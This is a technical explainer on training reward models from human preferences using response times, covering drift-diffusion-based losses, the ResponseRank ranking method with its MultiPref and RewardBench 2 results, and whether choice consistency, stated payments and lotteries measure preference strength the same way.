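Someone training a reward model usually has one answer and one time per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, handle this by assuming the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap d, with random jitter on the way. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. Then

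P(A over B) = sigmoid(2ad),

average time = a·tanh(ad)/d.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(ad), and dividing it by the average time gives d/a. With a barrier of 1, this ratio is the utility gap.

Response times add the most information when choices are nearly certain. With a barrier of 1, raising the gap from 3 to 6 changes the chance of choosing A from 99.75% to 99.9994%, a difference that is almost impossible to detect, but it halves the average response time.

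Since one comparison doesn't reveal either average, the training loss uses estimates:

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)².

Here Y is the choice, T is the recorded time and t is an estimate of the average time for such a pair. The network learns the gap r, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of it from ordinary training. When all the estimates are correct, the expression inside the square reduces to Y − T·r, which averages to zero. The loss is also Neyman orthogonal, which means small errors in t and r₀ have only a second-order effect on r.

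Sawarni and colleagues derive a variance formula for linear rewards, which we can use to calculate how many fewer answers a single pair needs when response times are recorded. Measuring a log-odds gap of 6 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 40,500 answers from choices alone, as an earlier table showed, but only about 1,200 with response times. For a gap of 1, the number falls only from 510 to about 430. These reductions assume that the drift-diffusion model is exactly right and that we know the barrier. Their loss also beat choice-only training in experiments on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including an image-preference task.

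If the barrier is unknown, the network learns d/a instead of d. Someone twice as cautious then appears to have utility gaps half as large.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' training method, ResponseRank, makes weaker assumptions. It sorts comparisons by a sign of preference strength, such as response time, and trains the network to give stronger preferences larger utility gaps. It does this sorting separately for each annotator, so a naturally fast annotator doesn't appear to have stronger preferences than a slow one.

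For two comparisons with predicted gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first appears stronger, the loss is minus the logarithm of

exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1).

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last and pushes both gaps to be positive. Gaps of 2 and 1 give the observed ranking a probability of 49%, while gaps of 1 and 2 give it 22%. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. As with Bradley–Terry, if no answers conflict, scaling up all the scores keeps reducing the loss. The ranking therefore constrains the relative sizes of the gaps but not their overall scale.

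Kaufmann and colleagues first trained small networks on 50 comparisons by simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. Using response times raised the distance correlation from 0.53 to 0.67 when choices and times were free of noise, but only from 0.50 to 0.56 when a drift-diffusion model generated them. Ranking all the annotators' comparisons together reduced it to 0.42 and 0.33, both lower than without response times.

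The test on real data used reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. All the methods trained on one person's choice per pair and differed only in how they ranked the comparisons. The scores are averages over 30 runs.

| What determined the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary Bradley–Terry loss) | 52.6 |
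| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| "Slightly" or "clearly" better | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Response times did no better than random numbers. The recorded times included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions, which may have hidden any connection with preference strength. The 0.6-point gain from graded answers wasn't statistically significant. There were more "slightly" than "clearly" answers, so the method couldn't match a third of the comparisons with one of a different grade.

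Agreement worked best, with gains on safety, mathematics and questions with several correct answers. It did as well as the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement took four judgements per pair. Using agreement as a soft label helped by only 0.5 points, which was also not significant.

The control tasks used the true difference in reward to indicate preference strength, so the results show what a nearly perfect signal can do. Without added noise, using this signal raised the final reward from 11.6 to 12.1 in a simulated driving task and from 21 to 168 for a swimming robot, but lowered it from 2,532 to 2,364 for a walking robot. Each setting had only five runs, so the uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval of ±202 around the swimming robot's 168.

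### Do the measures agree?

How consistently and quickly people choose between two responses depends on how easily they can tell them apart. How much they would pay for the better response, or what gamble they would accept to get it, depends more on how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better response almost every time in both cases, and probably quickly, but they would pay far more for the medical correction.

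Good laboratory evidence links faster choices to more consistent ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies of risky choices and of choices between earlier and later rewards, in which people decided faster when the utility gap estimated from their choices was larger. The connection is almost absent in MultiPref, where, for a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of −0.08 with agreement among annotators and 0.47 with text length.

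Caution can also make someone slower but more consistent. In the drift-diffusion model, if someone waits for twice as much evidence as we assume, their utility gaps will look twice as large as they are when we estimate them from choices alone, and half as large when we estimate them from the ratio of choices to times.

The poor match between stated amounts and the scores learned from choices suggests that money and choice noise measure different things. But the dataset has only one judgement per pair, so the training method may have set much of the spacing between the scores. A fairer test would be to ask many people about each pair, then compare the log odds of their choices with the average amount they state.

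We could check whether money and lotteries give consistent measures of preference strength by asking one more question. Someone who would pay $7 to get A instead of B, and $1 to get B instead of C, should prefer any gamble between A and C with more than a 12.5% chance of A to getting B for certain. If they refuse a gamble with a 30% chance of A, the two measures are inconsistent. In that case, the lottery answer is the better guide for an assistant choosing between a safe and a risky action, and the stated amounts are the better guide for deciding which prompts to improve first.
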